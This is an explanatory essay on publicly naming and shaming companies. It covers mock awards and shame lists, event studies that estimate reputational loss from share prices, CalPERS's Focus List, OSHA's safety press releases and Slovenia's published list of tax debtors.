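# Naming and Shaming Companies That Deploy Risky Technology

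## What is naming and shaming, and how could it change a company?

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a company and condemning what it did, in the hope that other people's disapproval will make it change. Tax offices do it with lists of debtors, campaigners with boycotts, and security researchers with the Pwnie Awards, which honour the best work in the field and mock the worst every year at the Def Con hacker conference. In August 2026 Microsoft won "lamest vendor response" for a blog post that researchers had read as a threat of legal action against people who publish flaws in its software. "This is a shame award. Don't forget to feel that shame," a host told the crowd, according to This Week in Security's *Microsoft wins 'lamest vendor' at Pwnie Awards 2026 for threatening security researchers* (2026). Nobody from Microsoft came to accept the award, so it could affect the company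 only through other people.

### Terms

Van Erp's *Shaming and Compliance* takes its definition of naming and shaming from the criminologist John Braithwaite: someone publicly identifies a person or organisation guilty of an antisocial act in order to embarrass the offender into behaving better. Naming is the factual part, in which somebody detects the conduct, attributes it to a particular company and makes it public. Shaming is the condemnation, and it may come from someone else. For instance, food inspectors publish hygiene scores to help diners choose, and newspapers then turn the scores into lists of "filthy restaurants".

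Shaming takes several forms. A mock award is a satirical prize that a jury gives to one winner for bad conduct. A shame list is an up-to-date public list of the worst performers on some measure, and a company can get off it by improving. A ranking orders companies from best to worst, so it can reward those at the top as well as embarrass those at the bottom. It becomes a shame list when somebody publishes only the bottom.

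Legal scholars whom van Erp cites treat shaming as a sanction that takes away status, as prison takes away liberty and a fine takes away capital. A ban takes away permission to act. Shaming alone does not fine a company or withdraw its permission, and nobody decides in advance how severe the penalty will be, because the public sets it. This makes shaming a form of informal governance, meaning pressure on conduct that does not rest on legal force. Shaming may still cost a company money through reputational loss, which is the part of its loss after exposure that fines, lawsuits and repairs do not explain, such as sales it forgoes because buyers no longer trust it. A company may reform without any such loss, or lose a great deal of money without reforming.

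### From a published fact to a changed company

In van Erp's model, naming leads to blaming, blaming to shaming, and shaming to compliance. "Blaming" here means only that the information reaches an audience. A finer version of the chain has five steps: someone publishes a fact, an audience learns of it, the audience disapproves, somebody with leverage over the company (perhaps a small part of that audience) acts or threatens to act, and the company responds.

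Any of these steps can fail. Newspapers often ignore press releases about minor penalties. The Pwnie Awards have also had trouble reaching an audience. Cimpanu (2026) complains in *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* that in past years it could take days or weeks to find out who had won. People who do learn of an offence may not care, since press coverage often presents white-collar crime as victimless or merely cunning. When every step succeeds, a company can respond quickly. Microsoft's post in May drew a public backlash from researchers, and within days the company said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people publishing security research, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

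Five audiences have the leverage that the fourth step needs, and they care about different things.

Customers can take their money elsewhere, though large buyers probably matter more than individual shoppers. In March 1988 American television networks broadcast footage of a tuna boat killing hundreds of dolphins. Environmental groups launched a boycott, and in April 1990 Heinz promised to sell only dolphin-safe tuna. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, doubt that shoppers forced the change, because marketing research found that people bought the cheaper can even when the difference was a penny. But larger customers, including restaurant chains and school boards, had also stopped serving tuna. Sponsors can apply similar pressure. When the football federation FIFA was accused of corruption, Visa, Adidas and Coca-Cola threatened to withdraw unless it cleaned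 up.

Workers can complain, organise or leave. Van Erp describes research on American press releases about workplace safety violations, which found that other workplaces near the offender improved only where unions were strong. This suggests that employees read the news and pressed their own employers.

Investors can put pressure on a company by selling their shares or voting against directors. However, in the stock-market studies that van Erp reviews, share prices fall after accounting fraud but not after environmental offences or human rights violations, so investors are a poor source of pressure over harm to third parties (people who do no business with the company).

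Professional peers may matter more than the general public, even though they hold no formal power. A study of Australian nursing homes found that the prospect of a media scandal did not in itself deter managers from breaking the law, and that managers cared about bad press only as far as their colleagues, families, neighbours and friends did.

Regulators and politicians can turn disapproval into law. The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where the investment fund Hermitage lobbied foreign newspapers to cover companies that abused their shareholders. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) found that coverage in the Anglo-American press made a company more likely to reverse the abuse. To separate the effect of coverage from the seriousness of the abuse, the study used Hermitage's portfolio at the start of the period, which influenced what the fund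 lobbied about. The publicity worked partly through the companies' reputation abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act.

### Managers' own embarrassment

Shaming can also work when the audience has no leverage over the company. In April 1992 the shareholder activist Robert Monks bought a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* titled "The non-performing assets of Sears". It showed the retailer's directors in silhouette and identified them by name. Monks had won only 12 percent of the vote in the previous board election and had no seat, so the directors could safely have ignored his proposals, but they adopted many of them. Dyck and Zingales attribute this to pressure from the directors' social circle. Monks said the advertisement was aimed at "their friends, their families, their professional associates", and his business partner, Nell Minow, told the two economists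 that people at the directors' country club still laughed at them about it a decade later.

If that is right, the choice of whom to name matters a good deal. Only people can feel shame, so a list that names only the corporation does little to shame the people in it.

The main early evidence for this route comes from Fisse and Braithwaite's *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), which drew mostly on interviews at large companies that had gone through a publicity crisis. Its 17 cases include the Ford Pinto, asbestos at James Hardie, bribery at Lockheed and the Air New Zealand disaster at Mount Erebus. Only a few companies suffered financially, but executives reported lost prestige for themselves and their companies, lower morale, distraction from their jobs and, for some, humiliation in the witness box. All 17 cases produced some worthwhile reform, although many companies made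 only piecemeal changes. Only five cases ended in criminal convictions.

The study is more useful as a description than as a test. Fisse and Braithwaite chose companies already in crisis and did not compare them with similar companies that weren't, and executives have reasons to tell an interviewer that they learned their lesson. Still, it is hard to see why executives would invent the embarrassment. The finding that they minded publicity even when it cost the company nothing has shaped much of the later research.

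Fisse and Braithwaite also wanted courts to sentence companies to publish the details of their offences. Fisse had argued earlier that such a penalty should aim to lower a corporation's prestige and prompt government intervention, rather than inflict a monetary loss. American sentencing guidelines later gave judges this power. The legal scholar Will Thomas says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Can You Name Ten Corporate Criminals?* that judges seldom use it. He praises one judge for publicising a company's guilt in another way. When the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire, the judge made its chief executive admit the company's guilt on each count separately, while the court read out each victim's name.

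Criminologists distinguish stigmatising shaming, which casts the offender out, from reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act but treats the offender as capable of better. Van Erp prefers the reintegrative kind as both more just and more effective, since an outcast has little reason to reform. Braithwaite (1989), in *The family model of the criminal process*, recalls an earlier argument that this danger is smaller with companies. A convicted teenager may come to think of himself as a criminal, whereas executives will probably still see themselves as "unfairly maligned pillars of respectability". But people so sure of their own respectability may not feel the shame at all.

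### What counts as a change

A specific effect is a change in the named company. General deterrence is a change in unnamed companies that saw what happened to others. General deterrence could easily be the larger effect, because a list names a few companies and many more can read it, but a study that looks only at the named companies will miss it. When environmental groups in the United States published lists of the biggest toxic polluters around 1990, the chemical industry's trade association wrote a code of responsible practice and made it mandatory for every member, whether or not it was on a list. One reason unnamed companies change is fear of being named next. The other is what van Erp calls moral education, in which a community condemns one company and so shows all the others what it no longer accepts.

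A change can also be substantive or cosmetic. A cosmetic change alters a company's statements or presentation but not the criticised conduct, and companies sometimes make one to draw attention away from that conduct. The two are hard to tell apart at first. Anyone could check within minutes that Microsoft's second statement had dropped the phrase "responsible disclosure", which researchers had found insulting, but finding out whether the company now treats researchers better means watching its behaviour over the following years.

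### Why success stories mislead

Many accounts of shaming describe a company that behaved badly, was exposed, and then improved. Even if the events happened in that order, the shaming may have had no effect.

One reason is that shamers pick the worst companies. In 1987 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, began to publish a Focus List of companies with poor returns and weak governance. In August 2010 it announced that the list worked, under the headline *CalPERS Focus List Improves Company Performance, Study Shows* (Mondo Visione, 2010). The figures in Top1000funds' *CalPERS' effect persists* look impressive. The companies' shares trailed their benchmark by 83.3 percent in the five years before CalPERS stepped in and beat it by 12.7 percent in the five years after.

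But CalPERS had chosen the companies largely because their shares had done badly, so their earlier performance was bound to look poor. Part of any terrible run is bad luck, which does not usually last, so such companies tend to move back towards average results whether or not anyone publishes a list. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Years earlier, in PLANSPONSOR's *The CalPERS Effect Is Weakening*, scholars had objected that many targeted companies would have rebounded anyway, and the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff had faulted the benchmarks in the favourable studies. By then the average gain also depended on a few big winners, and 61 percent of the companies were still underperforming after five years.

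Organisers also choose which results to publicise. Three months after the August announcement, CalPERS's staff gave its investment committee a fuller account in CalPERS's *Focus List Methodology* (2010). The yearly reviews had covered only companies on the public list. Over ten years, however, the fund had contacted 155 companies, and it had named only 59 of them. Its consultant, Wilshire, now compared these with the 96 that CalPERS had dealt with in private:

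| Time since first contact | 59 named companies, return against benchmark | 96 unnamed companies, return against benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.1% | +5.9% |
| 3 years | −1.0% | +24.5% |
| 5 years | −3.7% | +14.6% |

CalPERS named a company only if it had ignored the fund's concerns and was still underperforming after six months. The list therefore contained the most stubborn cases, so we shouldn't conclude that naming did harm. Unnamed companies also faced pressure, since each knew that the fund could name it. An earlier episode suggests that this threat mattered. In 1991 CalPERS tried a gentler approach without publicity, and only 2 of 12 companies reached an acceptable agreement with it, while 3 resisted even a meeting. The fund went back to publishing names the next year. The sample is small, and the fund's chief executive drew the lesson while defending the return to publicity,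 but the episode fits the idea that the prospect of exposure influences companies more than exposure itself. CalPERS gave up its public list in November 2010.

The same caution applies to the Sears story. Dyck and Zingales report that the shares beat the market by 9.5 percent on the day the board announced its changes and by 37 percent over the following year. Their source is a book by Monks and Minow, who ran the campaign. Sears had also been doing badly before the campaign, which is why Monks chose it.

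A third problem is that an earlier event may have caused both the publicity and the reform. Companies often reach the newspapers because an inspector, a prosecutor or a court has already found something, and van Erp asks whether the legal sanction, the publicity or the two together then produce compliance. We cannot tell from Fisse and Braithwaite's cases, because the executives who suffered in the witness box were there for an official proceeding. The effect of Brazil's blacklist of districts with heavy deforestation is also hard to isolate. Clearing fell after the government published the names, but landowners in those districts also faced more paperwork for clearing licences, and conservation groups arrived to help. A company may also change course before it is shamed. Microsoft withdrew its apparent threat about two months before it won the Pwnie, so the prize did not cause the withdrawal.

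A convincing test of naming and shaming compares named companies with unnamed ones that are otherwise similar, including in their past record and any investigation already under way. Researchers can seldom choose at random which companies are named, so most look for quasi-experiments, where an accident of timing or geography or an arbitrary threshold determined who was named.

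## When does public exposure cost a company money?

For a publicly traded company, the share price gives the quickest measure of what exposure costs. Investors who expect the company to lose customers or pay more for loans sell its shares, and the price falls within hours or days, long before lost sales show up in the accounts. Economists have used these falls since the 1980s to estimate reputational loss, and have found that it can far exceed any fine but depends heavily on whom the company harmed.

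### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share did when some news came out with what it would probably have done otherwise. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the news, often about a year, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market as a whole:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and the market falls by 1 percent on the day newspapers report a fraud. We would expect the share to fall by 1.2 percent, so if it falls by 5 percent, the abnormal return is −3.8 percent. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because the news may leak early, and then average over many companies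 so that unrelated news about individual companies cancels out.

An abnormal fall is not yet a reputational loss. The company may face fines, lawsuits and repair bills, and investors mark the shares down as soon as they expect them. False accounts call for one more deduction. The price before exposure was too high, and it would have dropped once the truth came out even if everybody had forgiven the company on the spot. So:

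reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − legal penalties − repair costs − reversal of earlier inflation

A hypothetical company that has overstated its earnings is worth $10 billion before the exposure, but would have been worth $9 billion with honest accounts. After the exposure it is worth $6 billion. It pays $0.4 billion in legal penalties and has nothing to repair.

| Part of the fall | Calculation | Amount | Share of the fall |
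|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of inflation | 10 − 9 | $1.0bn | 25% |
| Legal penalties | | $0.4bn | 10% |
| Reputational loss | the remainder | $2.6bn | 65% |
| Whole fall | 10 − 6 | $4.0bn | 100% |

The company loses more than six times as much through its reputation as through the law. But researchers count whatever loss remains after the subtractions as reputational, so the figure includes any unmeasured costs, such as the time managers spend on the investigation. The method also assumes that investors guessed the eventual penalties correctly on average, because researchers subtract what the company ended up paying rather than what investors expected on the day.

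### False accounts

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 companies that American federal authorities took enforcement action against for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Shares fell by an average of 25 percent on the day the first sign of trouble appeared, such as a corrected set of accounts or the departure of an auditor. The 384 companies with enough data lost a total of $152.5 billion. Legal penalties accounted for 8.8 percent of this, the loss of value that false accounts had added for 24.5 percent, and damage to reputation for the remaining two thirds. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

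The least certain number here is the inflation in a company's value, because nobody can observe what the company would have been worth had it told the truth. Karpoff and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the enforcement period by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. When they raised that ratio by half, the estimated reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. A subtler problem is that companies with false accounts may also overinvest to keep up appearances, so investors may learn from the exposure that the business never had the growth prospects they had imagined. Shares would then fall even if nobody expected customers or lenders to turn away, and the method would still count the fall as reputational loss. Trying other ratios helps with this problem, but I doubt that it removes it entirely.

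Other errors make the estimated losses too low. Of the 384 companies, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the data omit their shareholders' later losses. The reputational share was also larger at companies that spent on research or owned many intangible assets. We should expect this if that share measures trust, since a buyer of unproven technology has to trust the seller more than a buyer of gravel does. The statistical support for this pattern is fairly weak.

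Publication bias probably inflates the figures in this field, because studies that find a large fall in share price are easier to publish than studies that find none. In *Financial Crime and Punishment*, De Batz and Kočenda (2023) gathered 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crime, covering 17 countries. The average fall over the days studied was 4.8 percent, or 2.1 percent after they corrected for unpublished studies with weaker results. Measured per day, the published falls were more than three times too large. Accounting fraud still drew some of the heaviest losses. The correction applies to the whole fall, not just the reputational part, but it is a reason to trust the ordering of offences more than any particular percentage.

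### Forty British announcements

In American cases the news comes out in stages. A company discloses an inquiry, the regulator files charges, shareholders sue, and a settlement follows. The whole sequence takes more than four years on average. Karpoff and colleagues added up the falls in share price on these dates, but rumours may also have moved the price in between.

British regulators unintentionally provided a cleaner test. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange kept investigations secret until they had decided on a penalty, then published the offence and the amount in a single statement. Investors rarely sued afterwards because British law made it hard. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) began with 341 such statements, of which 83 concerned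 listed companies or their subsidiaries. It excluded every case in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands, or another announcement had affected the share price, which left 40 cases.

These companies' shares had an average abnormal fall of 1.68 percent over the three days around the statement. Fines and compensation together equaled 0.26 percent of the companies' value, leaving a reputational loss of about 1.4 percent. That loss is roughly nine times the average fine and a little over five times the fine and compensation combined.

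Reputational losses differed according to whom the company had harmed. In 26 of the cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable financial products or withholding news that shareholders needed. Reputational loss in this group was 2.31 percent. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders by making poor checks against money laundering, trading to move another company's share price, or failing to report its transactions. Shares in this group rose very slightly, by an amount that chance could easily produce. Regulators had fined this second group somewhat more heavily as a share of company value, so the size of the fine cannot explain why its shares did not fall.

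Lost profit could also explain the falls in share price. A bank that has to stop a lucrative practice is worth less, even if every customer stays. If this explained the falls, shares should drop further after misconduct that plainly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than after misconduct that did not, such as careless handling of customers' data. Armour and colleagues found no such difference among the cases that harmed customers and investors, though with about 25 cases the test could miss a moderate effect. Still, lax checks on money laundering also save a bank money, and shares did not fall when regulators put a stop to them.

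The embarrassment of being fined by a regulator was costly for companies that had mis-sold products to their own customers, but it seems to have cost little for those that had helped someone launder money. *The Times* was therefore only partly right when it complained in 2009 that "the embarrassment factor no longer counts for much" when regulators fined a company.

### Pollution

Pollution is the best-studied case of harm to outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke American environmental law lost market value, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69 percent on average. The size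 of the fall was related to the eventual fine or damage award, not to the type of harm or the cost of the clean-up. When cases that first came to light at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss remained unexplained, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Oddly, where the penalties in the study were known, they averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, yet the shares had lost only 0.62 percent. Perhaps investors had already expected part of the penalty, or a few small companies with enormous clean-up costs pulled the average up. Either way, the comparison shows no sign of an extra punishment on top of the legal one.

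Mirova points out that the sample ends before social media and before sustainable investing became common, so polluters might lose more now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases, and there was still no significant reputational loss on average. The falls may have been smaller because fines, though larger in dollars, had shrunk relative to the companies' value. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not wholly independent, though its newer cases are a fresh sample.

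### Counterparties and third parties

All of these results fit the rule that exposure costs a company more than its legal penalties when the people who do business with it have reason to fear that it will harm them. Karpoff and the economist John Lott put forward the reasoning in 1993. A saver who learns that a bank sold other savers bad pensions may move her money, and a lender who learns that a company's books were false will charge it more interest. Neither has the same reason to act on learning that the bank overlooked a corrupt official's deposits, or that the company polluted a river in another state, because the people harmed are third parties with no business to take elsewhere.

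The rule is based on self-interest, but people sometimes act for other reasons. The fishing boats posed no danger to the restaurant chains and school boards that stopped serving tuna. Harm to third parties can therefore reduce a company's sales if enough counterparties care about it, or worry that their own customers do. Judging by the evidence on pollution and money laundering, this happens too rarely to move the average share price.

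*Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU article by Armour and his co-authors, recommends that regulators fine companies much more for wrongs against third parties, because investors will not add to the penalty. This suggests that public exposure may not cost a technology company much when the people harmed are not its customers. For example, a man whom police wrongly arrest after a bad face-recognition match has no contract with the firm that sold them the software.

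### Crashes, recalls and data breaches

Air crashes and product recalls are a good test of the rule, because the people at risk are the company's own customers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin cite earlier studies that found important reputational losses after both. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's 1989 study of air crashes found that shares fell only when the airline was to blame. The rule implies this, since a crash that was nobody's fault gives passengers no reason to think the airline's next flight is less safe. Research reviewed by de Batz and Kočenda finds that these falls are smaller than those after accounting fraud. Fraud may cost more because it undermines everything the company has told its investors, lenders and suppliers, whereas a recall usually concerns one product.

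Data breaches should affect companies as recalls do when the stolen data belong to customers. Katherine Campbell and colleagues, who brought the event study to computer security in 2003, found a clear fall in share prices after breaches that exposed confidential data and no significant fall after other breaches, which fits the rule well. But the evidence on breaches is less complete than the evidence on crashes, because a company may say nothing about a breach, while an airline cannot hide a crash. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that unannounced breaches never enter the sample. New disclosure laws have also changed which breaches companies announce and how fast, so results from different decades are hard to compare.

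The newest figures come from a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that since 2023 has required listed companies to report any cybersecurity incident a reasonable investor would think important. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected 54 of these reports from 36 companies. Between the day before the report and five trading days after it, the shares fell by 3.07 percent on average. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49 percent, while larger companies gained 0.43 percent.

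Block used raw returns and did not subtract the market's movement, so a few bad weeks for small companies' shares could produce part of the gap. The study also did not deduct repair costs or lost business during the outage, which small companies are less able to absorb. Still, the figures suggest that a big company can report a serious breach without its shareholders losing much, which weakens the case for relying on investors to enforce good security. Reporting a breach is also a milder kind of exposure than a critic's accusation of negligence.

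### Bribery and short sellers

Bribery does not fit the rule neatly. Its victims are mostly third parties, such as honest competitors and the citizens of the country whose officials took the money. Yet *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* (Sampath, Gardberg and Rahman, 2018) attributed 81.8% of the lost share value to reputation. According to de Batz and Kočenda, other researchers have generally found little reputational loss after foreign bribery.

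Part of the conflict may come from how American law treats bribes. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids companies to bribe foreign officials and also requires them to keep accurate books. A company that pays bribes usually has to disguise them in its accounts, so investors who learn of a bribe usually learn that the company deceived them too. Sampath and colleagues also found larger penalties where executives were compromised, and where the bribery took place in less corrupt countries. Shareholders have reason to worry about dishonest executives, whoever the first victim was. I don't think the rule is refuted, but anyone defending it has to explain these penalties.

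Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and some publish damaging reports on the companies they have bet against. Albuquerque, Martins and Moutinho (2025) applied event-study reasoning to Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known short sellers. Short sellers' reports typically accuse a company of deceiving its investors, who are counterparties, so the rule predicts that the share price will fall. But the size of the fall is a poor measure of lost reputation. Short sellers look for companies whose shares are already overpriced, there is no fine to subtract yet, and nobody knows how much of the old price was inflation. Some investors may also sell simply because they expect others to. Accusations seem to cost companies money even before anyone has proved them. In the studies that de Batz and Kočenda pooled, share prices fell especially sharply after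 allegations.

### What falls in share prices leave out

Almost every study here begins with an official enforcement action, a company's own admission or a disaster, from which investors learned something new. A mock award or a shame list often condemns conduct that newspapers have already reported, and if investors already know the facts, the share price should hardly move on the day of the award. An event study could therefore find no effect on the share price even if the award embarrassed the company into reform. In terms of Van Erp's distinction between naming and shaming, share prices mostly respond to the naming.

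The studies also include only companies that were caught. De Batz and Kočenda cite an estimate that American authorities eventually catch and punish 3.5 percent of financial misrepresentation. A manager who knew that figure might reasonably risk a large reputational loss, so a large average loss after exposure does not by itself mean that the threat of exposure strongly deters companies in general.

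The people who caused the harm do not always lose money. The loss falls on whoever holds the shares when the news breaks, and the executive responsible may have left years earlier. Companies can also reform without losing much money, as most of those Fisse and Braithwaite studied did.

A share price reflects expected profits, and reform can push it in either direction. Investors may sell because they expect customers to leave, or because they expect the company to give up a profitable abuse, which a campaigner would regard as a success. They may buy if they think the company will win over its critics with an inexpensive gesture. Companies do make such gestures. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera (2024) compared 771 American companies before and after events that damaged their reputations, including events unrelated to the environment. Companies with damaged reputations adopted 24 percent more voluntary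 targets for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions, but those targets were less ambitious.

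## What do controlled studies of published names show?

Researchers cannot tell from share prices whether exposure changes how a company behaves, so they have to measure its conduct directly. Three bodies of research do this, on workplace safety in the United States, overdue tax in Slovenia and junk email from corporate networks, and naming improved conduct in all three. In the safety and tax studies, the clearest improvement came from companies that knew they might be named but had not been yet.

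### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states, and state agencies enforce it elsewhere. Together they were responsible for 8 million workplaces and made 75,000 inspections in 2016. The law also caps OSHA's fines. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from one inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. About one inspection in a hundred led to fines that high. David Michaels, the agency's director, called the practice "regulation by shaming".

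OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, it suggested in its press release that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, then listed faults such as missing guardrails. *The Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold as a quasi-experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. Comparing cases on either side of an arbitrary threshold is called a regression discontinuity design. The researcher allows for any gradual effect of larger fines and attributes a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold to whatever else changes there, in this case the chance of a press release.

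Johnson was mainly interested in neighbouring workplaces. OSHA had not announced its new policy to the public, so managers could learn of it only by seeing or hearing about a press release, and those most likely to do so worked nearby in the same industry. For each fine close to the threshold, Johnson therefore looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Johnson then compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the threshold with the neighbours of those fined just below it.

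The working version of the study, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), sets out the arithmetic. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces whose fines had crossed the line. But regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. To get the effect of an actual press release, Johnson divided one number by the other:

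effect of a press release = 0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Workplaces in the comparison group averaged 2.36 violations, so the drop was 73 percent. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. A story about a neighbouring workplace therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection does.

The improvement lasted for all three years. It shrank with distance but was still detectable at 50 km, and Johnson found no improvement in other industries at any distance. It also extended to the most dangerous kinds of violation, so employers were doing more than correcting their paperwork.

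Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The working paper had estimated at least 40, because the records contained about 20 inspections in each group of neighbouring workplaces and a press release did at least twice as much at each workplace as an inspection there. The larger number probably covers a wider area. In slides from a 2022 talk, Johnson estimates that workplaces within 50 km improved 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected every one of them. An industry has many more workplaces within 50 km than within 5 km, so the equivalent number of inspections depends heavily on the distance used.

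### Why the neighbours improved

Managers may have learned from the press release that OSHA really does inspect workplaces and issue fines, or they may have feared appearing in the newspaper themselves. Johnson found at least as much improvement on hazards the press release didn't mention as on those it did. If managers had simply concluded that OSHA was cracking down on certain hazards, they would have fixed the ones in the press release first.

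In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighbouring workplaces, while elsewhere it led to no improvement. Johnson got much the same result by comparing states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay dues. Workers with a union can take a story about a nearby plant to their own managers and demand changes. Employers without a union may also improve conditions to give workers less reason to form one.

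The evidence that safety improved is much better than the evidence on how much it improved. A workplace cannot have fewer than zero violations, but the estimated fall of 3.9 is larger than the average of 2.36 in the whole comparison group. Violations may have been much more common in unionised counties, but the estimate is more likely to be too high. The figures for serious accidents have the same problem. Near workplaces whose fines had passed the threshold for a press release, OSHA opened 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by a death or by three or more workers going to hospital. Dividing this by 0.26, as before, would mean that each press release prevented more accidents than would otherwise have happened. Such accidents are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the result a great deal.

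Johnson also found larger effects where local newspapers were strong, as we should expect if the story had to reach nearby workers and managers. Unions and local papers are both declining in the United States, and the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), warns that this may weaken the effect of press releases.

Customers sometimes acted too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after an OSHA press release described widespread safety violations at the company. A former director of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about the press release than the fine. A former director is not a neutral judge of the agency's success, but the remark fits the data.

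Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that press releases also led more employees to report misconduct to OSHA. The tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. Detected violations fell in Johnson's study, but tips send inspectors to the places with the most violations, which could explain the difference. Johnson checked for this effect by repeating the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, regardless of any complaint or accident, and the result barely changed.

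Other checks also supported the design. The effect disappeared when Johnson replaced the real threshold with arbitrary ones. Two OSHA regions had used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and in that period a similar effect appeared only in those regions. Fines did not bunch just below $40,000, as they would have if employers or inspectors had been manipulating them.

The main limitation is that the study covers the first few years of a policy that took managers by surprise, and press releases may frighten people less once they are routine. Johnson also has limited evidence on how naming affected the named workplaces themselves. They seem to have improved more than workplaces with slightly smaller fines, but the sample was small, and building contractors are hard to follow between inspections because they move from site to site. The study is strong evidence that naming deters other companies,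 but only suggestive evidence that it reforms the company named.

### Slovenia's list of tax debtors

Slovenia's tax office had trouble collecting overdue tax, partly because some debtors kept their money in Austrian or Italian banks, out of its reach. On 29 November 2012 parliament passed a law that let the office publish the name of every person and company owing more than €5,000 for over 90 days. For a company, the list also gave the name and address of anyone who owned more than a quarter of it. The first list went online on 15 April 2013, and the office's website recorded 874,301 clicks that day, in a country of about two million people.

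Because four months passed between the law and the list, researchers could separate the threat of naming from naming itself. Dwenger and Treber (2018), in *Shaming for Tax Enforcement*, obtained the payment records of 77,578 companies and 58,507 self-employed people. The law applied to all of them, so there was no untouched group for comparison. Instead, Dwenger and Treber worked out how exposed each taxpayer was. They counted the days between January and November 2012 on which it would have been on the list if the law had already existed:

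exposure = days with more than €5,000 of old debt ÷ all days in the period

A company with an exposure of 0.9 had to change its habits to stay off the list, while one with an exposure of 0.02 had to do almost nothing. Dwenger and Treber compared how the debts of more and less exposed companies changed after the law passed. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Their debts did move in parallel in the weeks before the law and diverged sharply afterwards. Companies just above the €5,000 limit also reduced their debts more than companies just below it.

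The threat reduced companies' old tax debt by 8.5 percent on average and brought in about €23 million, or 4 percent of a year's corporate income tax. Self-employed people reduced theirs by 5 percent. Total old debt fell from over €1.3 billion to about €1 billion in the same months, so a before-and-after comparison would have put the law's effect at more than ten times that €23 million. Dwenger and Treber consider their figures a lower bound, because the law may also have led all taxpayers to pay a little sooner, which their method cannot detect.

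The companies that responded most had the most to lose from a bad reputation. They sold to the general public, depended on the domestic market, or were either very small or very large. The owner of a tiny firm cannot easily blame someone else for its debts, and a very large firm attracts attention anyway. The sharpest change was in 207 companies that had been over the limit for more than four fifths of the period, but not all of it. Their average debt fell from more than €80,000 to about €5,000, roughly the limit, which suggests that many paid just enough to stay off the list.

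Another 2,886 companies had been over the limit every day. On average they did not respond, and they still owed between €50,000 and €60,000 each. Many probably couldn't pay. Across all Slovenian companies, 13.4 percent of those always over the limit were in insolvency proceedings, compared with 3.1 percent of those almost always over it. Dwenger and Treber excluded insolvent companies from their main analysis, but the remaining firms in this group were probably in poor financial health too.

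Naming itself achieved little. After the first list appeared, the debts of the companies on it fell by another 3.2 percent, about €2.1 million, but the effect soon faded, and later lists had no effect. Of the taxpayers on the second list, 96 percent had been on the first. Most debtors who would pay to avoid shame had already done so, so the list mainly contained those who could not pay or did not care. Publication may have made it harder for some debtors to pay by alerting banks and suppliers to their weak finances, although the law forbade banks and suppliers to use the list systematically for this purpose.

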